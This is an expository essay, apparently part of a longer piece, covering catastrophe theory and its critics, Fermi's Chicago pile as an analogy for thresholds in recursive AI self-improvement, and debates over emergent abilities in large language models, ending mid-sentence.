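V = x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax.

The system rests where the slope of V is zero, so x³ − bx − a = 0. A valley merges with the hump beside it where the curvature is zero too, so 3x² = b. Putting x = ±√(b/3) into the first equation gives

4b³ = 27a².

On a chart of a against b, this curve has two branches that meet in a sharp point at the origin. The potential has two minima between the branches and one outside them. Near the critical point, the mean-field magnet has the same potential, apart from scaling, where x is the magnetization, a is the external field and b is how far the temperature is below T_c. The two branches are the magnet's spinodal points.

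Now fix b at 3, which puts the branches at a = −2 and a = +2. Raise a slowly from −3 to 3 and then lower it again:

| a | x while a rises | x while a falls |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| −2 | −2.00 | 1.00, then jumps to −2.00 |
| −1 | −1.88 | 1.53 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| 2 | −1.00, then jumps to 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

Where both branches exist, the state depends on where the system has come from, which is called hysteresis. The jump is 3 when b is 3 and about 1.7 when b is 1, and there is no jump when b is zero or negative. Zeeman calls b the splitting factor and a the normal factor. The cusp also allows what he calls divergence. As b rises from −1 to 3, the system ends up near +1.73 if a stays at +0.01, and near −1.73 if a stays at −0.01.

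The numbers in the table depend on the assumption that the system stays in its valley until the valley vanishes, which Thom's theorem does not guarantee. With enough noise to move it into the deeper valley, the system would jump at a = 0 in both directions and show no hysteresis. Zeeman knew this, and in his model of boiling, water ordinarily turns to steam where the two valleys are equally deep, but superheated water can stay liquid until its valley vanishes.

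### A beam that snaps

Zeeman's physical examples include the buckling of a beam, a problem that goes back to Leonhard Euler in the eighteenth century. A simplified version shows how a cusp can come out of ordinary mechanics. Take two rigid rods of unit length and join them end to end with a hinge, whose spring, of stiffness k, tries to keep them in line. Squeeze the far ends together with a force P, and push sideways on the hinge with a force f. When each rod tilts by an angle θ, the hinge bends by 2θ, the far ends approach each other by 2(1 − cos θ), and the hinge moves sideways by sin θ. The energy is

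V = 2kθ² − 2P(1 − cos θ) − f sin θ.

Write P_c for 2k. For small angles, with P close to P_c, and leaving out a constant factor, this becomes

V ≈ θ⁴/4 − 3(P/P_c − 1)θ² − 3(f/P_c)θ,

which is the cusp with b = 6(P/P_c − 1) and a = 3f/P_c. Below P_c the rods stay nearly straight. Above it they bow to one side, and a push against the bow makes them snap across when 27a² = 4b³, or

f ≈ 1.89 P_c (P/P_c − 1)^(3/2).

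If the compressing force is one per cent above P_c, a sideways push of about 0.19 per cent of P_c makes the rods snap. At four per cent above, the push must be eight times as large. The stiffness of the spring determines P_c, so anyone with a spring and some weights could predict the snap and then check the prediction.

Engineers could work this out without Thom. His theorem also guarantees that the small terms left out of the approximation, and slight flaws in the rods, can shift the cusp or distort it a little but cannot turn it into something else. Stewart says that in physical applications generally, the physicist starts from an established theory and deduces the catastrophe from it. He calls these methods "successful and sound", and even the theory's harshest critics accepted some of them.

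### Choosing axes for a war and a prison

Outside physics, Zeeman often worked in the opposite direction, starting with a sudden jump and looking for variables to use as the axes. He gave five signs of a cusp: two distinct modes of behaviour, sudden jumps between them, hysteresis, an inaccessible middle, and divergence. A process that showed more than one of these was a candidate. His standard example is a dog that is both angry and afraid. Following the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, he measured rage by how far the dog's mouth was open and fear by how flat its ears lay. A dog that is very angry and very afraid is likely to attack or flee rather than do anything in between.

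The war model, which Zeeman developed with Carlos Isnard, replaces rage with threat and fear with cost. The behaviour axis runs from all-out attack through blockade and neutrality to appeasement and surrender. When threat and cost are both high, public opinion splits into hawks and doves, and the government keeps adjusting its policy to win more support, which holds the nation in a valley. Zeeman deduced that a threatened nation may make one concession after another and then suddenly declare war, while a nation at war may escalate as the costs rise and then suddenly surrender. The delay before either event is the hysteresis, and compromise is the inaccessible middle.

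These predictions sound plausible, but Zeeman's description mentions no particular war. It gives no scale for threat or cost either, so nobody can say in advance how much more threat would lead to the declaration of war. He also proposed a butterfly version with two more control parameters, which adds a third body of opinion that favours negotiation. The theory therefore has one surface for nations that compromise and another for those that don't, and one has to know the nation to choose between them.

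The prison model did use data, which Zeeman and four colleagues took from a study of disturbances at Gartree prison in England in 1972. Tension was the normal factor and alienation the splitting factor. They measured tension by adding up sickness reports, applications to the governor and welfare visits, and alienation by adding up punishments and segregation. The model implies that in a prison with little alienation, disorder should rise and fall smoothly with tension. In a badly alienated prison, tension should build up quietly until trouble breaks out, and order should return only after tension has fallen well below the level at which the trouble began. The researchers plotted the records and interpreted the scatter of points as evidence of two cusps.

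But it is unclear whether those sums measure tension and alienation, since prisoners report sick when there is flu about as well as when they are frustrated. The theorem can't settle what the axes measure, because it allows any smooth relabelling of them. Fitting the cusps to the same year's disturbances also doesn't show that the model can predict the next one. Critics called the variables arbitrary and the statistics improper. The economist Rosser (2003) defends the theory in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, but he finds most of the criticism of this example valid.

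### The case against the models

The main critics were the mathematicians Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler. Their long critique was circulating as a Rutgers University preprint by February 1977. That spring Gina Kolata reported on the dispute in *Science* under the headline "Catastrophe Theory: The Emperor Has No Clothes", bringing it to readers well beyond mathematics. Zahler and Sussmann published a shorter attack in *Nature* later that year, and the full critique appeared in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 1978. *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (Sussmann and Zahler, 1978), a further version, uses the Isnard–Zeeman war model as its test case.

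Their best-known charge is that the catastrophes in these models only restate that discontinuities exist. Someone who has noticed that nations go to war suddenly draws a surface with a fold in it, then presents the fold as an explanation of the suddenness. This criticism seems right for the war model but goes too far if applied to the cusp itself. The cusp implies more than the existence of a jump, such as a different threshold on the way back and no jump at all when the splitting factor is low. These implications are useful only if the axes can be measured, as they can for the rods.

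Sussmann and Zahler also argue that the models use no deep mathematics and that Thom's theorem is inherently uninformative for applications. The theorem applies only where there is a potential, and a modeller who already has one, as with the rods, can find the folds with elementary calculus. A defender can answer that the modeller can still use the theorem to determine which small terms are safe to ignore. That matters in optics and engineering, where the equations have such terms, but it is little use to someone whose only equation is the cusp.

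They called the models' hypotheses ambiguous or far-fetched, and considered the numbers attached to some of them, such as those for Gartree, spurious. They also argued that one can fit any surface to a set of points, so an estimate made in one region can never establish the shape of the whole. Rosser replies that this argument would rule out testing any nonlinear statistical model. He is right, but the warning against extrapolation is still valid, especially for a theorem that is only local.

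Other objections concern the theorem's conditions. A system with a single state variable always has a potential. With two variables, where x changes at a rate f(x, y) and y at a rate g(x, y), a potential exists only if a small change in y affects f exactly as much as a small change in x affects g. Foxes and rabbits fail this test, because more rabbits lead to more foxes, but more foxes lead to fewer rabbits. Such systems can cycle, which a system that always moves downhill on a potential can't do. Yves Balasko, an economist who had used catastrophe theory himself, came to agree with the critics that few economic models have a potential.

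Time cannot be a control parameter, although many applications used it as one. The theory assumes that the controls stay nearly constant while the state settles, and time cannot be held constant the way an experimenter can hold a load constant while a beam comes to rest. Zeeman relied on this use of time in *Scientific American*, where he argued that four control parameters are enough for one common class of processes because the world has three dimensions of space and one of time. Thom replied that one can sometimes embed a catastrophe in a larger system that includes time. Rosser accepts this in principle but thinks it would be very hard to verify in practice.

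Finally, the seven catastrophes cover only a few of the ways systems change abruptly. Zeeman had claimed that wherever gradual pressure produces a sudden effect, "the process must be described by a catastrophe". This is false as stated. For example, a steady state can give way without warning to a large oscillation, and supercooled water freezes through a chance fluctuation while the liquid state is still a local minimum of free energy. Sussmann and Zahler concluded that better and simpler mathematical tools were available.

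### Replies and concessions

Defenders complained first about accuracy. Poston (1978), in *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*, says that letters to *Nature* pointed out many errors and misquotations in Zahler and Sussmann's critique, and that Zahler's reply added new ones. Zeeman was one of the letter writers. Poston also says that Zahler and Sussmann attacked a model of how proteins lose their folded shape without knowing of two later papers on it, which had already answered every objection that didn't rest on misrepresentation. A satire also appeared in 1979, under the names "Fussbudget and Snarler".

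The criticisms of the war model still hold, but on the main point Zeeman had been more careful than his critics' summary suggests. In his 1976 article he called the dog model phenomenological and admitted that it did not yet explain the behaviour. He looked for the missing mechanism in the brain, where a mood might be a stable state of a network of neurons. He acknowledged that brains also have rhythms, which the theorem doesn't cover, and that no complete theory of jumps between rhythms existed. His readers were more likely to remember the pictures than these reservations, and the same article included cusp models of self-pity and the stock market and a butterfly model of anorexia.

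Rosser considers John Guckenheimer's essay *The catastrophe controversy* (1978) one of the more balanced assessments. Guckenheimer, a mathematician who worked on similar problems, had raised the difficulty about time in 1973, well before the public dispute. According to Rosser, mathematicians commonly think that enthusiasts oversold the theory, that the later disdain for it is overdone, and that it is a proper method in the right circumstances.

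Thom eventually sided with Zeeman's critics. In 1983 he wrote that the main criticism, that the models were inadequate in practice, was "in essence well founded". He had always been more interested in using the theory to classify analogous situations and understand reality than to make predictions, and he defended it on those grounds. Such a theory may have value, but it does not help a prison governor predict riots.

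In the Navy's review of the same year, Stewart described most existing social-science models as qualitative and speculative, although a growing number of researchers were running proper experiments. Johnson and Lacher recommended funding applied projects only if they named their variables, argued for the model's plausibility, and explained which variables they would measure and how. They listed confusing the model with reality as a reason to reject a proposal. They also said that researchers had done practically no work on the statistics needed to detect a catastrophe in data.

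### Did economists reject too much?

Economists went further in rejecting catastrophe theory than Guckenheimer or the Navy's reviewers. By the time Rosser wrote the working paper that a journal published in 2007, hardly any leading economics journal had mentioned the theory for a decade. He agrees that there had been a fad and that many applications violated the theorem's conditions, but argues that the profession rejected good work along with the bad. He counts Tönu Puu and Martin Beckmann's models of regional trade, which satisfy the conditions, among the good work. He also discusses Hal Varian's 1979 business-cycle model, perhaps the most influential of all. In Varian's model, income adjusts quickly while the capital stock changes slowly, so the economy can jump between high and low activity. Household wealth acts as a splitting factor, which allowed Varian to distinguish a simple recession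 from a long depression.

Rosser's main example is Zeeman's 1974 model of stock-market crashes. It has two kinds of trader. Fundamentalists know what a share is worth and buy when it is cheap, while chartists buy because the price is rising. The state variable is the rate at which prices change. Excess demand from fundamentalists is the normal factor, and excess demand from chartists is the splitting factor. The market moves smoothly when chartist demand is low, but that demand grows as prices accelerate, and a crash becomes possible. After a crash, chartists behave more like fundamentalists.

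Zahler and Sussmann called this model unscientific because the chartists did not have rational expectations, meaning they did not make the best use of the available information. Most financial economists in 1977 would have agreed. Then in 1986 Fischer Black suggested to the American Finance Association that markets might contain "noise traders", and on 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones average fell 22 per cent. Models with more than one kind of trader are now common, and some papers that use them cite Zeeman.

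Rosser is convincing on this objection, and the critics were wrong. Zeeman's idea about traders came back into favour, but by Rosser's own account the newer models seldom use catastrophe theory as such, and the idea that trend-followers destabilize a market doesn't need Thom's theorem. Rosser also admits that the requirement of a potential is a serious problem for many economic applications. A more recent step-by-step guide for economists, *Catastrophe theory and economic modelling at the back of an envelope*, concludes that the theory has limited relevance to their models. It seems that economists had good reasons for setting most of the applications aside but gave a bad reason for rejecting the best-known one.

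### What survived

The name "catastrophe theory" disappeared from the scholarly literature more than the mathematics did, though Szpiro writes that the theory itself suddenly disappeared. Thom's classification is now part of bifurcation theory, the general study of how a system's behaviour changes as its parameters vary. By 1983 Stewart could chart about twenty extensions of the classification to systems with symmetry, random forcing and other complications that the original theorem leaves out.

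Statisticians also worked out how to fit a cusp to data, starting with Loren Cobb in 1978. If random noise of strength σ jostles a system in a potential V, then in the long run the system spends time near each value of x in proportion to

e^(−2V(x)/σ²).

This gives a single peak when there is one valley, and two peaks inside the cusp. For instance, when b = 3, a = 0 and σ² = 2, the system is about nine times as likely to be near either valley floor as near the hump between them. A researcher can let a and b depend on measured quantities, look for the values that make the data most probable, and compare the result with a model that has no cusp. This partly answers the charge of spurious measurement, but it can't show that a cusp produced the data, since a sample drawn from two different populations would also have two peaks.

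In one of the few economic applications, Fischer and Jammernegg (1986) used Cobb's method to analyse American inflation and unemployment from 1957 to 1983. They placed the cusp point at about 7 per cent for both unemployment and expected inflation, and found that the economy jumped to the upper sheet in 1973–74 and again at the end of 1977. A later fitting method, GEMCAT, has been criticized for having so many parameters that it will find cusps where there are none. In *Catastrophe models and the expansion method*, Casetti (1997) blames many of the negative reactions to the theory on oversimplified applications that were not designed for statistical testing.

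The episode probably had its greatest influence on research into tipping points. The fold, also called the saddle-node bifurcation, is the kind of tipping point assumed in much of the work on critical slowing down. In 1978 Ludwig, Jones and Holling published a model of the spruce budworm, an insect whose numbers in Canadian forests can suddenly explode. In 1986 Carl Walters used a fold to study how to keep catches of Great Lakes trout high without causing a collapse. In 2003 Florian Wagener analysed a model of a polluted lake and found that a kind of cusp described in Thom's book guarantees a threshold between two outcomes, although his paper never mentions catastrophe theory. In ecological models like these, the fold follows from assumptions about how the animals feed and breed, or how a lake takes up pollutants, much as the cusp follows from the spring and the rods.

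## The nuclear chain reaction as a model of self-improving AI

The threshold in a nuclear reactor also follows from a known mechanism, the multiplication of neutrons, and the physicists who built the first reactor in 1942 knew almost exactly where it lay. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, used that reactor to explain how AI progress might suddenly run away through recursive self-improvement. In this process, AI systems do some of the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research better.

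### Yudkowsky's comparison

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a post from a long argument between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who thought runaway self-improvement unlikely. They later published the exchange as a book. The post lists sources of discontinuity, including the cycle, a process whose output becomes its next input. Yudkowsky argued that a cycle can produce a sudden change even though the same thing happens each time round. His example was the "pile" of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's group stacked in a squash court at the University of Chicago.

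When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. If k is below 1, every chain of fissions eventually dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows. Adding a layer of uranium changes k only slightly, but a change from 0.9994 to 1.0006 is enough to turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows. Yudkowsky remarked that students in Chicago would have been harmed if Fermi had expected layer 57 to behave much like layer 56.

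He called the analogy inexact because discoveries, unlike fissions, are all different, and a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He therefore didn't expect a self-improving AI to grow smoothly at a calculable rate, though he thought one might still ask what its average multiplication factor was. In a 2013 technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he put the question in economic terms, as one about the returns on reinvested intelligence, and treated the size of those returns as an open problem.

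Yudkowsky was arguing that a feedback process can have a threshold that matters enormously, which is a weaker claim than the no-warning argument. A commenter named Tyrrell pointed out that Fermi used a model to predict where the change would come, so the story could equally well favour Hanson, who also had a model. Another reader replied that Fermi's model described a mechanism and gave predictions he could test beforehand, whereas Hanson was extrapolating roughly from a few historical events. Both points seem right, but they don't settle whether anyone has a model of AI research as good as Fermi's model of the pile.

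### How Fermi's group found the threshold

A pile below the threshold already reveals how far it has to go. Suppose a source inside it supplies S neutrons per second. These produce kS more in the next generation, k²S in the one after, and so on, for a total of

S(1 + k + k² + …) = S/(1 − k).

The pile multiplies its source by 1/(1 − k):

| k | Multiplication of the source | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|
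| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.9994 | about 1,670 | 0.0006 |
| 1 and above | no steady level | – |

The reciprocal of the multiplication is 1 − k, so it falls to zero at the threshold. As the pile grew, Fermi's group measured the neutron activity inside it, plotted a quantity proportional to the reciprocal (adjusted for the pile's changing size), and extended the curve to zero. To use invented figures, suppose the multiplication is 10 at layer 38 and 30 at layer 50. The reciprocals are then 0.100 and 0.033, and a straight line through them reaches zero at layer 56. Fermi himself predicted that the pile would become critical between layers 56 and 57.

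On 2 December 1942, with layer 57 in place, the group withdrew the last control rod in stages. The rod absorbed neutrons, so each withdrawal raised k a little. According to Yudkowsky's retelling, Fermi pointed to the spot on the chart where the pen would level off, and within a few minutes it did. This happened several times before 11:30, when an automatic safety rod dropped in and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. At 3:25 that afternoon, he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the trace would keep climbing.

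The mathematics of a pile going critical is that of a continuous phase transition, though the term applies only loosely because a pile is not in equilibrium and has no free energy to minimize. The chance that a single neutron starts a chain that never dies out is zero up to k = 1 and then rises continuously. At k = 1.0006 it is still below one in a thousand. As k approaches 1, the pile also takes longer to settle after each movement of the rod, an effect called critical slowing down. Yudkowsky's example of a discontinuity is therefore a continuous transition, the kind that gives the most warning.

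### Why the pile took two minutes to double

Crossing the threshold was undramatic because of a small delay. About 99.35 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 come out at once, and in a graphite pile they last about a thousandth of a second. The other 0.65 per cent come from fragments that decay later, after about 13 seconds on average. Including them, the average time from one generation to the next is

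0.0065 × 13 s + 0.001 s ≈ 0.086 s.

At k = 1.0006, each generation is 0.06 per cent larger than the last, so the reaction doubles in about 1,150 generations, or roughly 100 seconds, which is close to the two minutes Yudkowsky gives. Over the 28 minutes that Fermi let the pile run, doubling every two minutes multiplies the intensity by about 16,000. Without the delayed neutrons, the same k would have doubled the intensity about every second, much too fast for someone pulling a rod by hand.

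The delay protects the operators only while the chain reaction needs delayed neutrons to keep going. Above k ≈ 1.0065, prompt neutrons alone can sustain it. At k = 1.02, the intensity would double about twenty times a second. Fermi's group had gone less than a tenth of the way from k = 1, where the reaction becomes self-sustaining, to k ≈ 1.0065.

AI Impacts, a research project that looks for large jumps in technological trends, has separately examined whether nuclear weapons were a discontinuity in explosive power. It found a jump in energy per unit of weight equal to thousands of years of earlier progress, but no clear jump in cost-effectiveness. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and had the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. The jump in energy per kilogram comes from the energy stored in atomic nuclei, but crossing k = 1 does not by itself release much of that energy. The Chicago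 pile, for example, crossed the threshold and ran at about half a watt.

### The corresponding threshold in AI research

To apply the analogy, one needs a quantity to play the part of k. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an essay published by the research organization Forethought, sets out the usual candidate. It starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

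dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way, and β is positive if ideas become harder to find. Now suppose that AI systems can do the research as well as people can. The labour is then the available computing power C multiplied by the efficiency with which the systems use it, so L = CA, and

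dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If C is constant, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the return to research effort, roughly the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of effort.

Two hypothetical cases show how the threshold affects the speed of growth. In both, the first doubling of A takes a year. In the first case, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before. In the second, the values are swapped, so each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer. After two doublings, the cases are only seven weeks apart, but ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take 7.5 years above the threshold and 14 years below it.

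The change at the AI threshold is much less visible than the one in the pile. Below k = 1, the pile's neutron intensity levels off, whereas AI progress below its threshold continues indefinitely at a declining percentage rate. Above k = 1, the intensity grew at a steady exponential rate, but above the AI threshold the equation gives faster-than-exponential growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. Nobody expects a literal infinity, and Ord assumes that some limit would apply before then.

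### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The equation with L = CA describes a future in which AI can do all the research. For the present, when people and machines share the work, the most detailed attempt is by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They note that earlier studies of software, including a 2025 report for Forethought by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, put past progress below the threshold if one leaves out the loop through AI capabilities. When that loop is included, progress in algorithmic efficiency accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

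1. The return to research effort. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so, very approximately, have the inputs to research, so Cunningham and colleagues set this at 1.
2. The gain in capability from more efficient algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. It rises by about 6.5 points when training computation increases by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume better algorithms have the same effect.
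3. The increase in effective research effort from each extra point on the index. They have almost no direct evidence about this.

The threshold is roughly a 15 per cent increase in research effort for each point, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

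Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison with February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent and studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude has since gained 16 points, and Anthropic's engineers now report that it makes them about four times as productive. That is a compounded productivity gain of about 9 per cent per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

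How secure is that conclusion? The estimates they list for algorithmic progress range more widely than the single figure they use. Keeping everything else in their calculation fixed gives these values for the product:

| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | Product if AI doubles productivity | Product if AI quadruples it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3 times (their choice) | 0.28 | 0.56 |
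| 3.5 times | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10 times | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Combining the highest estimate of algorithmic progress with the engineers' own figure puts the industry above the threshold. This result is probably too high, since faster growth in research inputs may explain the faster algorithmic progress, which would mean a lower return to effort. Still, published estimates are enough to move the result from below the threshold to above it.

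An average since early 2025 may also understate the current gain per point. Suppose productivity rose to 1.4 times its starting level over the first eight points and to 4 times that level over the last eight. Each of the last eight points would then have raised productivity by about 14 per cent, just short of the threshold.

A second calculation in the same paper suggests that the threshold is further away. If companies divide their research budgets sensibly, the third quantity equals the share spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor that older studies put at 0.15 to 0.3. To reach 0.15, companies would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on that share, though they think it is still low compared with spending on salaries and experiments. It may be changing quickly, since OpenAI reported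 in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Two of the paper's authors described the calibration as very loose and a first draft in a note published by METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems. They added that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Acceleration that runs out

Even a product above 1 might not stay above 1. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If the compute used by the two parts adds up, the improved part eventually uses almost none, and improving it further achieves little. Some parts also have little room to improve. A process that already runs at half its maximum efficiency, for example, can improve only by a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts for such reasons. Shortages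 of data or of computing power for experiments could also end an acceleration.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps with the harvest but takes the low-hanging fruit. Some early evidence comes from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each one per cent improvement took about 16 hours of work, according to The Decoder. When METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to continue from an already fast version, the models contributed only a little. The estimate is at least an attempt to measure how much work an improvement takes, but METR calls it very uncertain, and the contest covers only one narrow kind of research.

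### What Fermi could do that AI companies can't

The reactor shows that researchers can measure their approach to a threshold even when the outcomes on either side of it are very different. AI research may well have such a threshold, but nobody can yet measure the multiplication factor well enough to use Fermi's method to forecast when research would cross it.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research as the strength of the self-improvement feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this number is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. The paper explains why watching capabilities rise is not enough to tell whether the number is above 1. Just above 1, the amplification is so slow that at first it looks like ordinary acceleration. More money or computing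 power can also speed up progress without changing the number.

Fermi had a similar difficulty, because the pen rose after every movement of the rod, both below and above the threshold. He resolved it by leaving the rod still and waiting to see whether the trace levelled off. AI companies keep adding staff and chips, so the equivalent of the rod is always moving. They could still estimate the feedback directly, for example by giving some research teams older models and similar teams newer ones, then comparing how much they get done. Cunningham and colleagues ask for randomized trials of roughly this kind.

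Measurements inside a single company could also miss the threshold, because in Burtsev's model improvements spread between laboratories. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. An improvement shared equally between them then grows by a factor of 1.1 per cycle, although neither laboratory alone is above the threshold. Similarly, no single layer of the pile could sustain a reaction.

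The time between generations matters as much for self-improving AI as it did for the Chicago reactor. Ord borrows the term "generation time" from chain reactions and epidemics, and shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. He illustrates the extreme case with an old model by Ray Solomonoff, in which computers design faster computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, speed becomes infinite after four years. But if designing and making new chips takes at least six months, growth settles into an ordinary exponential with a six-month doubling time. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

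A long time between generations is less of a safeguard for AI than it was for the pile. The pile's reaction took more than a thousand generations to double, so its operators could take many readings as it grew. A new AI model might bring a large gain in a single generation, so developers could get only a few readings before a weak feedback loop became a very strong one.

Ord also argues that no measurement over a limited range can prove or rule out growth to infinity, since that depends on the returns at every later level of capability. This is correct, but people worried about safety have little reason to care about infinity in particular. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, which uses assumed values, the reproduction number never reaches 1, yet feedback still brings human-level AI forward by 2.7 years and a more advanced level by about 22 years. Ord similarly notes that a simple tenfold speed-up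 would produce a decade of progress each year without crossing any threshold.

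## Emergent abilities in larger language models

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt also used uranium as an example in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), the essay that brought Anderson's phrase "more is different" into AI safety. A little uranium does nothing special, but a large amount packed closely together sustains a nuclear reaction. Similarly, a single molecule of water isn't wet. In the series that contains the essay, *More Is Different for AI*, Steinhardt argued that machine-learning systems had already changed in kind as they grew, and that people should expect more such changes.

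His main evidence was four examples from machine learning. In the series' *Appendix* he called extrapolating from so few cases "pretty sketchy", and looked to other sciences for a starting estimate. He found emergence throughout them, especially in biology, and made it his default expectation for AI. But a list of things that changed in kind as they grew can't show how often growth has this effect, because nobody collects the cases where it didn't. The examples also give little evidence about whether such changes come without warning. Fermi, for instance, knew in advance which layer of uranium and graphite would make his pile critical.

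### Predictable loss and unpredictable skills

A month later, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that particular skills could appear abruptly in large models, even though the models' loss falls along a smooth curve (*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, 2022). Loss is how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) on average over a large body of text, and it falls as developers add training data, computation and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The researchers compared this to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day.

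A well-known example of an emergent ability is three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2020. Accuracy was about 1 per cent at 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, guessing gives a score of 25 per cent. DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30 per cent below 6 billion parameters and 60 per cent at 280 billion. The largest model is dozens of times the size of the small ones, so these figures alone don't show how abruptly the score rose between them. The model sizes are closer together in a third example, Google's programming models, which solved 6 per cent of problems at 68 billion parameters and 13 per cent at 138 billion, after very little improvement over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

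Ganguli and colleagues concluded that harmful abilities might also appear only in large models and be hard to anticipate, which is close to the no-warning argument. They added that even abilities that don't appear abruptly can surprise developers, because people can ask a language model about anything, and its developers may not know of an ability until somebody happens to ask for it. The makers of *AI Dungeon*, for instance, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found ways to make the game discuss any topic.

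### A definition with unpredictability built in

The name "emergent abilities" comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a survey that Wei, Tay and colleagues published in the summer of 2022. They adapted Steinhardt's definition of emergence and called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They added that nobody could therefore predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models.

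Emergent abilities are unpredictable in a narrow sense. If every small model scores at chance, simple extrapolation predicts that larger models will too. But another measurement on the same small models might have revealed what was coming, and the definition doesn't rule that out. Since "emergent" here partly means unpredictable by simple extrapolation, finding that emergent abilities are unpredictable in this way is not a discovery. Which abilities fit the definition is still an open question.

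Wei and colleagues also called the change a phase transition, which they described as a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen by examining smaller systems. Physicists don't include unpredictability in their definition, and they have used small grids to locate the percolation threshold to many decimal places. The no-warning argument relies on two separate premises, that AI capabilities undergo phase transitions and that earlier measurements provide no warning of them. Under the looser definition used by Wei and colleagues, anyone who accepts the first premise has already accepted the second.

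The survey's evidence came from many earlier papers, and every model in it is now long out of date. These are some of the points at which an ability first appeared:

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, writing out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
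| Word problems, reasoning step by step | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word keeps its meaning in a new context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Many other examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by researchers. Its creators used the term "breakthroughs" for sudden improvements on some tests. Models went from scoring near zero or chance to scoring clearly higher on tasks such as unscrambling words, transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet and answering questions in Persian.

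The last row of the table shows a case in which experts underestimated the effect of scaling up an existing design. GPT-3 had done no better than chance on that test, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. They proposed training a model of similar size with a different design. Google's PaLM later passed the test with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the computation.

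The thresholds in the table depend on who trained the model and how, unlike the temperature at which iron loses its magnetism. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters performed near chance while PaLM with 62 billion performed above it, perhaps because of better training data. At first, models seemed to need 68 billion parameters to follow written instructions, but other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion.

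### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Wei and colleagues had noted that scoring might explain part of the effect, because a test that gives credit only when a long answer matches exactly can hide small improvements as they accumulate. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in models whose scores were flat. The BIG-bench paper had reported the same pattern. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) developed this explanation mathematically in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

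Suppose that the loss per token on some task falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, as (c/N)^a, where c and a are positive constants. The probability of getting one token right is then

p = e^(−loss) = e^(−(c/N)^a).

If a correct answer has L tokens, the test demands all of them, and errors are independent, then

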